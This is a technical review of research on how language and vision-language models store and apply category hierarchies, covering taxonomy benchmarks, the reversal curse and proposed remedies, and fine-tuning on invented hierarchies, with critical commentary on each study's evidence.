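To find out whether vision training had taught the models new category inclusions, Qin and colleagues also asked about inclusions directly. Their second dataset, TAXOMPS, takes the 276 pairs of narrower and broader terms from TaxonomiGQA and asks, for example, whether it is true that a cat is a feline. Each pair also has four negatives, for a total of 1,380 questions. Most of the models did well, and each scored about the same as its vision-trained counterpart, except Llama-3.1.

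Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training left the models' knowledge of categories largely unchanged but made them better at using it. To support the claim about knowledge, they compared the word vectors at the models' input and output. Using a method designed to bring out hierarchies, they calculated how similar each model's vectors were for every pair of categories. Within each pair of models, these similarities correlated at 0.95 or more, and both versions matched WordNet about equally well, at around 0.4. Vision training also didn't bring the vectors of narrower and broader words closer together relative to unrelated words.

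To support the claim about use, Qin and colleagues examined the Qwen2.5 pair as it processed scene questions. In most layers, a model was more likely to answer correctly when its vector for "dog" in the description was closer to its vector for "mammal" in the question than to those for the negatives. This link was often stronger in the vision-trained version. That version's vectors for whole questions also separated true hypernyms from negatives more clearly. However, the analysis covers only the pair with the clearest gap, and only questions where the right answer was no. They acknowledge that it also doesn't establish that these differences cause the better answers.

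The evidence that knowledge stayed the same is weaker than it looks, because TAXOMPS is much easier than the scene questions. In a scene, the model may have to find the dog among as many as 20 objects, check its colour and connect it with "mammal". For example, when asked whether a dog is a mammal, the text-only model might give "yes" a probability of 60% and the vision-trained version 95%. TAXOMPS counts both as a yes, but the weaker association may fail in a long description. Training that strengthened the association would then raise scene scores without changing TAXOMPS scores, even though the model's knowledge had changed.

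Vision training did make a difference on harder direct questions. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) gave models the name of a species and asked them to choose its order, family or genus from four similar options. It compared the language models inside several vision-language models with the original language models. Vision training improved Qwen2.5's hierarchical consistency on all five taxonomies tested and InternVL2.5's on four, but LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 did not improve as widely. Qwen2.5's two versions had similar results on TAXOMPS, so the easy questions there may well have hidden a gain in knowledge.

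It is also unclear whether pictures caused the gains, since vision training adds text as well. To look for an effect of the pictures, Qin and colleagues measured how much the members of a category look alike. Equines, for example, look more alike than animals in general do. Greater visual similarity predicted higher conditional accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL (coefficient 0.52, standard error 0.19) but not clearly for the text-only version (coefficient 0.23, standard error 0.17). The coefficients differ by 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.25 if they are independent, so the comparison does not establish that visual similarity matters more for the vision-trained model.

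A tester could add the relevant inclusion to the description to find out whether the model lacks that knowledge or fails to use it. If the text-only model caught up once the text said that a dog is a mammal, missing or weak knowledge would explain its errors. Tan and colleagues tried something similar with the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, placing a complete taxonomy of 200 bird species in the prompt. The share of birds it classified correctly at every level rose only from 66% to 75%, so it failed to use some of the inclusions it was given, although it also had to find the right entry in a long list.

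### Naming the species but missing the family

When the scene is a picture, the model has to recognise the object as well. Tan and colleagues made about one million four-choice questions from six taxonomies of animals, plants, food and artefacts. The three wrong options came from the same level as the right one and were those that another model rated most similar to the picture. These are some of their results for plants and animals:

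| Model | Plants: species | Plants: every level | Animals: species | Animals: every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 17.7% | 41.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 54.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 63.8% | 43.0% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.3% | 37.9% | 95.9% | 41.8% |

BioCLIP 2, which matches pictures of organisms with their names, has the largest gap. It nearly always picks the right species, but for most plants and animals it gets at least one broader category wrong.

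For the other models, lucky guesses account for part of the gap. If GPT-4o knows a share $k$ of the animal species and guesses evenly among the four options for the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.64,$$

which gives $k = 0.52$. About 12 points of its 64% would then be luck, and a lucky guess at the species is no help with the family. If GPT-4o was right at every level only for species it knew, it managed this for about 83% of them. Dividing by all its correct species answers instead gives 67%.

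Lucky guesses don't fully explain the inconsistency, though. When Tan and colleagues replaced the similar answer options with random ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 94% of the plant species, so probably few of its correct answers were guesses. Yet it was right at every level for only 70%.

Given an animal's name instead of its picture, GPT-4o chose the right category at every level 97% of the time, well above even the corrected 83% for pictures. GPT-4o therefore seems to know many inclusions that it fails to apply to pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because the text questions went to a later version of GPT-4o and included species that it could not recognise in pictures.

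Tan and colleagues attribute the open models' errors to their language models. Given only names, the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right at every level for 64% of the plants and 52% of the animals, so many of Qwen's errors with pictures probably reflect missing knowledge of the names. But probes recovered the hierarchy almost perfectly from the language model's vectors for the plant names, and Tan and colleagues infer that it stores the hierarchy but cannot express it. However, the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples. Their success requires plants of the same family to have similar vectors, but it doesn't require the model to connect those plants with the family's name.

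Consistency also depends on the form of the question. When Tan and colleagues split each four-choice question about birds into four yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hierarchical consistency fell from about 44% to 16%. A model that chooses the best of four taxonomic orders may not answer "yes" for that order and "no" for the other three.

### Training models to apply a hierarchy

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of plants with questions at several levels. Its hierarchical consistency rose from 18% to 29% on plant pictures and rose more on plant names, from 64% to 85%. Its score on animal names also rose, from 52% to 66%. The training contained no facts about animals, so the model must have become better at using what it had already learned, or at handling this type of question.

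To improve on the fine-tuning described earlier, which made their model list even animals under "Plantae", Li, Zheng and Ling developed VL-Taxon, which answers in two steps. The model first works down from kingdom to species to name the organism, then uses that name to answer the question, again working down the hierarchy. Li, Zheng and Ling fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half of their plant species and used reinforcement learning on the other half, rewarding correct answers. The table gives hierarchical consistency, including for versions without one part of the method:

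| Model | Plants | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.7% | 19.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.8% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
| VL-Taxon (7B) | 63.0% | 43.7% | 60.7% |
| VL-Taxon without naming the species first | 49.6% | 34.6% | 54.6% |
| VL-Taxon without written reasoning | 58.1% | 41.0% | 55.3% |

VL-Taxon did better than a model ten times its size on plants and animals, and this time training on plants did not ruin its answers about animals. Leaving out the first step, naming the species, lowered consistency by 6 to 13 points but changed species accuracy by no more than about 4. Naming the species therefore helps mainly by tying the answers at different levels to the same organism. The improvement is useful in practice, but much of the consistency comes from the procedure itself.

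He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, trained a model's internal vectors to resemble those of a biology model such as BioCLIP 2. They combined this with reinforcement learning in which the model was told to answer without written reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-2B, reinforcement learning alone raised hierarchical consistency on plants from 6.5% to 9.2%. Adding vector matching raised it to 12.8%, which means the model still got at least one level of the taxonomy wrong for about seven in eight plants. Vector matching added less than one percentage point to species accuracy, so most of its benefit came at the broader levels.

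### Broader terms that the model never saw with pictures

In all these studies, a model may have learned from captions that pictures of sparrows go with the word "bird". In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility. They connected a language model to DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without any text. They kept both models fixed and trained only a small network between them, which converts DINOv2's output into vectors that the language model can take as input.

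The training questions asked whether a picture showed something from one of 1,216 narrow categories, such as a koala. In the strictest version, none of the 53 broader terms, such as "animal" and "bird", appeared in training. Xu and colleagues then asked about those terms using new pictures. They scored the answers with macro F1, which averages separate scores for "yes" and "no".

With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the score was 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. In tests with smaller models, replacing the language model's learned weights with random ones brought performance close to chance. The link from "sparrow" to "bird" must therefore have come from text, and the model could apply it to pictures.

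Xu and colleagues next tested whether the models followed a rule that whatever counts as a crow counts as a bird. They shuffled the labels so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. A model following the rule would say that the kayak pictures contain a bird. Qwen3-8B's score fell to 50.0, roughly chance. When they shuffled labels only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, the score was 79.8.

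The pictures in a category apparently have to resemble one another, but they don't have to match the category's label. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues swapped the labels of whole categories, for example giving bird names to school supplies. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the same data with correct labels and 34.7 for always giving the more common answer. The difference between correct and swapped labels was not statistically significant.

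A plausible explanation is that the small network converts similar pictures into similar vectors. A new picture from a group with bird names would then produce a vector close to those for several birds, which the language model associates with "bird". The model could then apply broader terms correctly without reasoning that "this is a crow" and "every crow is a bird". A new picture from a group containing kayaks, hummus and bandages would have no comparable neighbours.

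The results for individual categories fit this explanation. Models did better on broader terms whose members look alike, but the language model's accuracy on a category's inclusions in text did not predict its accuracy in applying the term to pictures. Models also did worse on the three terms at the top of the longest chains, such as "hardware" above "tool" and "kitchen tool". That could mean that they struggle to combine several inclusions, but Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on fewer texts that call a spatula hardware.

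## The reversal curse and whether it concerns category inclusion

Someone who reads that a sparrow is a bird can use the fact both to explain what a sparrow is and to give an example of a bird. Language models are much worse at this. If the training data states a fact in only one direction, a model often can't retrieve it in the other, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is misleading for categories because "a sparrow is a bird" does not imply "a bird is a sparrow".

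### Thirty invented celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested models on facts that could not have been in their original training data. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then paired these at random to get facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description was supposed to fit only one person.

The researchers presented 30 facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first. They presented another 30 in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, which made 3,600 training sentences. These are the results for the largest version of GPT-3 after fine-tuning:

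| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The first row exaggerates the contrast a little. Questions in the trained order asked for a name, while reversed ones asked for a whole description, which the model had to reproduce exactly. The second row doesn't have this problem, because its reversed questions asked only for a name, and GPT-3 still got none right. Guessing among the 30 names would have gotten about 3% right. GPT-3 may have done worse than that because it answered with names from the description-first facts, which it had learned to produce after a description.

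A model could also have learned something too weak to change its top answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons. The correct name was slightly less likely on average in 11 of them, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so these results are not independent.

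Changing the training settings did not help, and neither did switching to Llama-7B. When trained on 100 facts of each kind, with 100 paraphrases of each fact, a small GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and still scored 0% in reverse. But when Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 could reverse it at least 96% of the time. The models could therefore reverse a statement in the prompt, but not one they had learned through fine-tuning.

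To look for the same problem with real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered 79% correctly, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Because GPT-4 had supplied all the parents' names itself, its accuracy on these pairs fell from 100% to 33%.

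This is a less direct test because the researchers did not know which facts GPT-4 had seen in which order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

These failures are not contradictions in the sense used for the earlier tests. GPT-4 was instructed to answer "I don't know" when it didn't know, and a model that can't name a woman's son has not denied that she has one.

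### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

An autoregressive model predicts only the next word, so training on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" raises the probability of the film's title after her name. It does not train the model to predict her name from the title, because the title comes later.

In probability theory, the two directions are linked:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

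A language model calculates the probabilities of what follows "A is" separately from those of what follows "B is", and training on "A is B" directly adjusts only the first set. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this training may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove a version of this for a very simple model with one layer, building on a 2024 result by Zhu and colleagues. The model's knowledge is a table $Y$, in which the entry $Y_{B,A}$ is how strongly the word A supports predicting the word B. If the model trains on the two-word text "A B" with loss $L = -\ln P(B \mid A)$, then

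$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -(1 - P(B \mid A)).$$

This is negative, so training keeps raising the entry, and the probability of B after A approaches 1. The entries for predicting a word from B never change, because B never appears as context. If they all start at zero and the vocabulary has 1,000 words, the probability of A after B stays at 1 in 1,000. Larger models share many weights between facts, so this result isn't guaranteed for them, but the equal probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3 are close to this prediction.

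The same asymmetry appears in ordinary training as well as in fine-tuning on invented people. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a question gave A and required B, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with the order reversed.

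### Which statements can be reversed

"Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" is an identity statement, because the name and the description refer to the same person. Identity is symmetric, so the reverse must also be true. "A spaniel is a dog" has similar grammar but places one category inside another, so it implies that some dogs are spaniels, but not that all dogs are.

| Statement | Same relation, items swapped | Is the swap valid? | Valid converse |
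|---|---|---|---|
| Tereshkova was the first woman in space | The first woman in space was Tereshkova | yes | the same |
| A vixen is a female fox | A female fox is a vixen | yes | the same |
| No dog is a fish | No fish is a dog | yes | the same |
| A spaniel is a dog | A dog is a spaniel | no | Dogs include spaniels |
| Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother | Cruise is Pfeiffer's mother | no | Cruise is Pfeiffer's son |

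Jeon and colleagues separate these cases by writing a fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its valid inverse as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the same relation stated from $B$ to $A$. Over-reversal occurs when a model accepts a swapped statement that the fact does not support. The celebrity experiments avoid this problem because each description applies to only one person, and the question about parents changes "mother" to "son".

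A model that reversed everything would therefore fail on inclusion. Three of the twelve earlier questions about spaniels, dogs, mammals and fish have the answer yes. If the model also said yes to the reverse of those three, it would get nine of the twelve right but violate asymmetry every time it accepted a true inclusion. A model that never reversed anything could get all twelve right.

A fair test of reversal for categories has to ask for the valid converse, and also check that the model rejects the false swap. Suppose a model learns that every A is a B, where A is the narrower category. There are three likely patterns of answers:

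| What the model has learned | Do Bs include As? | Is every B an A? |
|---|---|---|
| The inclusion, usable from both ends | yes | no |
| Only that A and B go together | yes | yes |
| Nothing it can use from B's end, so it says no | no | no |

The second model would get full marks if the test included only the first question, and the third would if it included only the second. A severe reversal curse could also raise a model's asymmetry score for gap-filling, because the model would rarely produce "robin" when given "bird".

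Asking a model for an example of a category is also unfair unless the test accepts several right answers. A model that names poodles when asked for a kind of dog may still know that spaniels are dogs.

### Whether the word "is" causes the curse

*Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reversal curse to the ambiguity of "is", which can express equality or link a subject to a noun phrase. If this were the cause, a model might fail to reverse "A is B" because it can't distinguish a statement of equality, like the sentence about Tereshkova, from a statement of category inclusion, like the one about spaniels.

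But the curse also appears where nothing is ambiguous. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs of invented names, using "has a feature" for one direction and "is a feature of" for the other. The training data included half of the pairs in both directions, so the model could have learned how the two phrases relate, but it got 0% of the remaining reversals right.

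They also give an example from the American national anthem. GPT-4 could supply the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but not the line that comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", a failure that no interpretation of "is" can explain.

The best evidence that the training signal matters comes from an experiment that changed it while keeping the sentences the same. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, used GLM, a family of models that can learn either to predict the next word or to fill in a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. They fine-tuned two sizes on the invented celebrities and tested name-first facts:

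| Model | Training task | Same order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Predict the next word | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Fill in hidden text | 72% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | Predict the next word | 72% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Fill in hidden text | 63% | 74% |

If the models had failed because the sentences were ambiguous, changing the training task should not have helped this much. The reverse scores are higher than the others because the reverse questions require a short name instead of a long description.

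Shaki and colleagues base their view on experiments in which models learned that equality is symmetric. But their questions named both items and asked for a yes or no, so the models did not have to retrieve a missing name. The ambiguity of "is" affects whether a reversal is valid, but it doesn't explain why a model fails to retrieve a valid one.

### Questions that name both categories

Language models can be much better at recognising an item than at retrieving it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. When the training sentences put the name first and the question gave the description, the models scored between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 on open questions. When given four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared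 with 25% for guessing.

The description-first facts produced the opposite result. Given the description, the models scored at least 84 on open questions but between 22% and 31% on multiple choice, which is about the level of guessing.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models retrieve facts. When prompted to recall the most relevant fact before answering, the fine-tuned models they checked began with a name at least 70% of the time. Starting with the name retrieves the fact only if the training sentence also began with the name. The result is also evidence against the idea that the models just chose the name they had seen alongside the description, since names and descriptions appeared together equally often in both sets of facts.

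Yes/no questions about categories resemble the multiple-choice test because they name both items. To answer "Do dogs include spaniels?", a model can start from "spaniel" and recall that it is a dog, without retrieving "spaniel" from "dog". The curse should therefore affect answers to these questions much less than answers to a request for kinds of dog. It could still matter if the model had learned the fact only as "dogs include spaniels" and tried to recall it from "spaniel".

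Written reasoning may help in the same way. A model that can't name a woman's son from her name could go through famous people and recall each one's mother. This search is long for film stars but short for common dog breeds. But as Jeon and colleagues point out, reasoning can use only the facts that a model retrieves.

### Training on reversed text

The most obvious remedy is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues reversed the word order of each training example and added the reversed text to the original data. "Every spaniel is a dog" would become "dog a is spaniel every". This gives the model practice in predicting "spaniel" after "dog" without training it on the false claim that every dog is a spaniel. The model can distinguish reversed text from ordinary text by its word order, much as it can distinguish two languages.

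Reversing the order of all the words works poorly for longer names, because "golden retriever" becomes "retriever golden". On the task with invented names, this method got 96% of the reversals right for two-word names, 17% for three-word names and 2% for five-word names. Keeping the words of each name in their original order raised all three scores to 100%. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing only the order of the segments worked equally well when the segments could be as long as the names.

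The method also worked on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Given six facts about a person, an ordinary model never produced the full name, while a model trained on reversed text with names kept intact did so 99% of the time. Neither could identify a person from a birth date alone. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the other facts, so the model apparently learned to predict it from those facts together rather than from any single one.

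The gain was smaller for real people. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to name a celebrity from a parent's name. Given ten attempts at each question, the ordinary model succeeded on 3.9% of the questions and the best model trained on reversed text on 10.4%. Even the better model failed on most questions, perhaps because such small models had not learned many of the facts in either direction. Both models answered only about 4% of the forward questions correctly.

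### Masked diffusion and over-reversal

Masked diffusion models are trained to restore randomly hidden words, as BERT is, rather than to predict the next word. To write a text, they start with all the words hidden and fill them in over several steps.

This appears to explain their advantage, because hiding A in "A is B" makes the model predict A from B. But Jeon and colleagues point out that a gap before "is B" and a gap after "B is" are different positions, so success with the first need not carry over to the second. They show how it can in a model with one layer, where B's contribution to the score for A is

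$$\alpha \times Y_{A,B}.$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B supports A, regardless of B's position in the sentence, and $\alpha$ is how much the model attends to B from the gap. Training the model to restore A in "___ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$. The query "B is ___" uses the same entry, so this training also raises the model's support for A there, as long as the model also attends to B in that position.

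Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two positions are positively correlated, but only under assumptions about the model's vectors that they don't claim hold in practice. They therefore also trained one-layer models on pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", always in the same order. With sequences of ten symbols, the masked diffusion model restored the right letter 99% of the time in the trained order and 43% in reverse. An autoregressive model scored almost 100% and 0%. The diffusion model's reverse score ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%, depending on how it encoded position.

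The letters have no meaning, so that 99.8% shows only that the model has learned that they belong together in either order. The same mechanism applied to the category statement "a spaniel is a dog" would help with "dogs include spaniels", but it would also make "spaniel" more likely after "a dog is a", which is over-reversal. Jeon and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns the meaning of an inverse relation, or when reusing a stored association does harm.

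They then fine-tuned larger models on facts in one direction. The table gives accuracy in the direction the models had not trained on. The first two columns of results cover parents and children, and the last covers a more varied set of facts called T-REx.

| Model | Type | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
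| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoregressive | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Autoregressive | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen-3.5, the newest autoregressive model in the comparison, got at least 99% of these facts right in the trained direction and at most 3% in reverse, so the curse has not disappeared from recent small models. None of the models here has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026. The training text of those larger models also states many common facts in both directions, which would hide the curse in everyday use. These facts probably include most common category facts, since people write both "spaniels are dogs" and "dogs such as spaniels".

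### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the curse by adding training sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They did not reverse any facts or change the training task. The added sentences contain no new information about anyone, but they change the weights that training produces.

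The researchers prove two theorems about a model that learns which husband belongs to which wife. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The model has a single layer and always pays equal attention to the name and the relation.
- The vector for "wife of" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband of", and the vector for "name of" is zero.
- Among all the weights that fit the training data by a fixed margin, training settles on those with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours simple patterns. There must be only one such solution.

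If the model trains only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", it gives every wife's name the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. If the training data also includes the identity statements, the model gives the correct name the highest score.

A simplified case with one couple shows why. Leave the relation aside for a moment and consider a table of how strongly each name supports each answer. Training on the husband fact and the two identity statements sets three entries to 1, and the reverse fact is the unknown $x$:

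| Answer | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 (identity) | $x$ (reverse) |
| Bob | 1 (husband) | 1 (identity) |

The nuclear norm of this table is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ if $x = 0$ but 2 if $x = 1$, because the two rows are then the same. Training that favours a small norm therefore fills in the reverse entry. Without the identity statements, both entries marked "identity" can be zero, and the norm is 1 if $x = 0$ and 2 if $x = 1$, so the reverse entry stays at 0.

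With $x = 1$, Alice and Bob tie as answers when the question mentions Bob, so the relation has to break the tie. The model has learned that "husband of" favours husbands' names, and "wife of" is the exact negative of "husband of", so it favours wives' names. The second assumption thus builds in the fact that the two relations are opposites, which a real model would have to learn. The theorems also require one-to-one pairs, so they don't cover category inclusion, in which spaniels, poodles and terriers all fall under "dog".

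Ma and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B with 100 randomly matched couples. Training on the husband facts alone left the model's accuracy on the reverse questions at zero, and adding the identity statements raised it to nearly 50%. The plain wording, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work, so they had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each husband fact six times. The longer wording is trivially true, but it shows the model that "wife of" is the inverse of "husband of", and it makes "Alice" the answer to a question about wives.

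The model also tended to learn a shortcut for the new questions, copying the name it had just read, which led it to say that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy fell with longer names, from close to 100% when each "name" was a number that the model reads as a single unit to 10% for names of three units.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict internal representations instead of words could partly overcome the curse, though its representations of different concepts became more entangled as the model got deeper. Adding memory layers improved the results.

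### One fact or two entries

A model that answers correctly in both directions may have stored one fact that it can use either way, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. They trained BERT-Large to restore hidden words in sentences, and trained Gemma-3 4B, an autoregressive model from Google, to predict a complete sentence after reading a copy with some words hidden. Many of the training facts appeared in both directions, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one.

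The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the first item in a fact, such as the celebrity's name in a name-first sentence. The item was still in the models' input, but they never had to fill it in.

| Dataset | BERT-style training | Gemma with hidden words | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
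| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the invented symbols, they used small models trained from scratch instead of BERT and Gemma. A fourth dataset contained invented categories.

The models could therefore retrieve the first item in reverse only if training had made them predict it. Access to the words on both sides was not enough. This fits the results for the identity bridge, which also trains the model to predict the first name, although from a different cue.

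Coda-Forno and colleagues next compared each model's internal vectors just before it answered the forward and reverse questions about the same fact. If both answers drew on a single representation, these vectors should have been closer together than those for unrelated facts, but they were far apart with both kinds of training. The researchers also used a probe to look for a distinctive step from a fact to its reverse and found none. In Gemma, that step resembled the step to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it mostly resembled the step to another fact about the same item.

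This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The vectors come from just before a model produces its answer, and the two questions have different answers, so the vectors could differ even if the model had used the same stored fact for both. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe could detect only simple, linear patterns.

Two entries would be consistent with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, even though it relies on shared storage. In their one-layer model, predicting A from B uses $Y_{A,B}$, while predicting B from A uses $Y_{B,A}$. Each entry works for both word orders, but training must fill in each one separately. If A is never the target in training, $Y_{A,B}$ never gets the update that would make A the answer, which matches the zeros in the last column.

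A more direct test would alter a fact in one direction and check whether the reverse changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite a study by Meng and colleagues, who altered individual facts inside autoregressive models and found that the changes did not carry over to the reverse direction. Those models, at least, seem to store the two directions separately. If the same is true of categories, a model could agree that spaniels are dogs and that dogs include spaniels because it had learned each statement separately.

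## Training models on new category hierarchies

With real categories, nobody can tell which inclusions a model has memorised and which it has inferred. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing categories. If they write every training sentence that contains "grud" or "abme", they know exactly what the training text states about gruds and abmes, and any correct answer it doesn't state must come from inference, association or luck.

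### A real hierarchy under invented names

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, started from a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations. They replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then presented the facts in 2,200 short articles in a loosely encyclopaedic style and tested four kinds of question:

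- *Rephrasings* state a trained fact in new words without changing its direction.
- *Reversals* ask for the valid converse. A model that has read that gruds are a type of abme has to infer that abmes include gruds.
- *Syllogisms* combine two facts. If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, gruds are rony.
- *Category holdouts* concern categories about which the articles state only the parent category. The model has to infer everything else.

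Each question had four possible answers, and the researchers checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The wrong answers were true of something else in the hierarchy. For example, "gruds are zept" was a wrong answer because telks, not gruds, are zept.

Lampinen and colleagues gave the articles to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, in three ways. They fine-tuned it on the articles, put a random eighth of them in its prompt, or fine-tuned it on the articles plus inferences that a language model had drawn from them. Overall, the model did better with articles in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage was small for rephrasings, larger for reversals and syllogisms, and minimal for category holdouts. Fine-tuning with the added inferences worked better than ordinary fine-tuning and, in many cases, better than putting articles in the prompt.

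Adding inferences to the training text is useful in practice, but its success is weak evidence that a model can infer one stored fact from others. The added text can state converses and conclusions outright, and in those cases a model made the inferences earlier, with the articles in its prompt.

### Reversal by association

Ordinary fine-tuning still produced above-chance scores on reversals, although the same model scored close to zero on reversed celebrity facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding hierarchy helped. Suppose a model is trained on the statement that birds include eagles and later has to complete "eagles are a type of ___". If it was also trained on statements that eagles have wings and that birds have wings, it can connect "eagle" to "bird" through "wings" without reversing the original statement.

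A model that relied on this association would also accept the false swapped statement, "birds are a type of eagle". The reversal test could not detect this error, because its wrong answers replaced one of the items and kept the relation.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested the associative explanation on a hierarchy ten times as large, with models trained from scratch and 64 possible answers per question. In one version, models could use associations to find the answer. In the other, the questions and wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy, so the options shared most of their associations. Models did fairly well on held-out facts, including reversals, in the first version and worse in the second. The associative explanation predicts this result, but wrong answers from the same branch would also make the test harder for a model that reasoned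 imperfectly.

A simpler experiment in the same study dropped the hierarchy and used 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, such as "contains" and "subset of". The model trained on 20,000 facts in the forward direction and on 19,800 of their converses. It scored close to zero when tested on the other 200 converses from memory, even though it could reverse a fact given in its prompt.

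Category holdouts isolate inclusion better than the other tests in these experiments, because the model can rely very little on association. If the articles say only that a new category falls under gruds, the model must infer from that one inclusion that its members are abmes and rony. Gemini did very poorly on these questions, whichever way it received the articles.

The poor result with the articles in the prompt may instead be due to missing information. On their largest datasets, presumably including this one, the researchers left out seven articles in eight because long prompts confused the model. If only one article stated a category's parent, seven prompts in eight would lack the fact needed to answer the question. Even if eight articles stated it, about a third of prompts would contain none of them, since $(7/8)^8 \approx 0.34$. Fine-tuning used all the articles, so missing articles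 can't explain its failures.

### Inference from the prompt and from the weights

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." They compared the likelihood of six statements about troff and yomp, using "all", "some" and "no" in both directions. This is a better test of inclusion than the reversals because the options include the right answer, "All troff are yomp", and its false converse, "All yomp are troff".

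Fine-tuning Gemini on the pairs raised its score somewhat above chance. It did much better with the pairs in its prompt, and better still after fine-tuning with added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues think that association could again explain the modest success of ordinary fine-tuning. A model that links troff to glon and glon to yomp may link troff to yomp. Linking terms this way fails with "some", since some dogs are pets and some pets are fish, but no dogs are fish.

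However, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on syllogisms with the material in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. Models evidently have to learn how to draw inferences from a prompt, and several experiments suggest what this learning requires.

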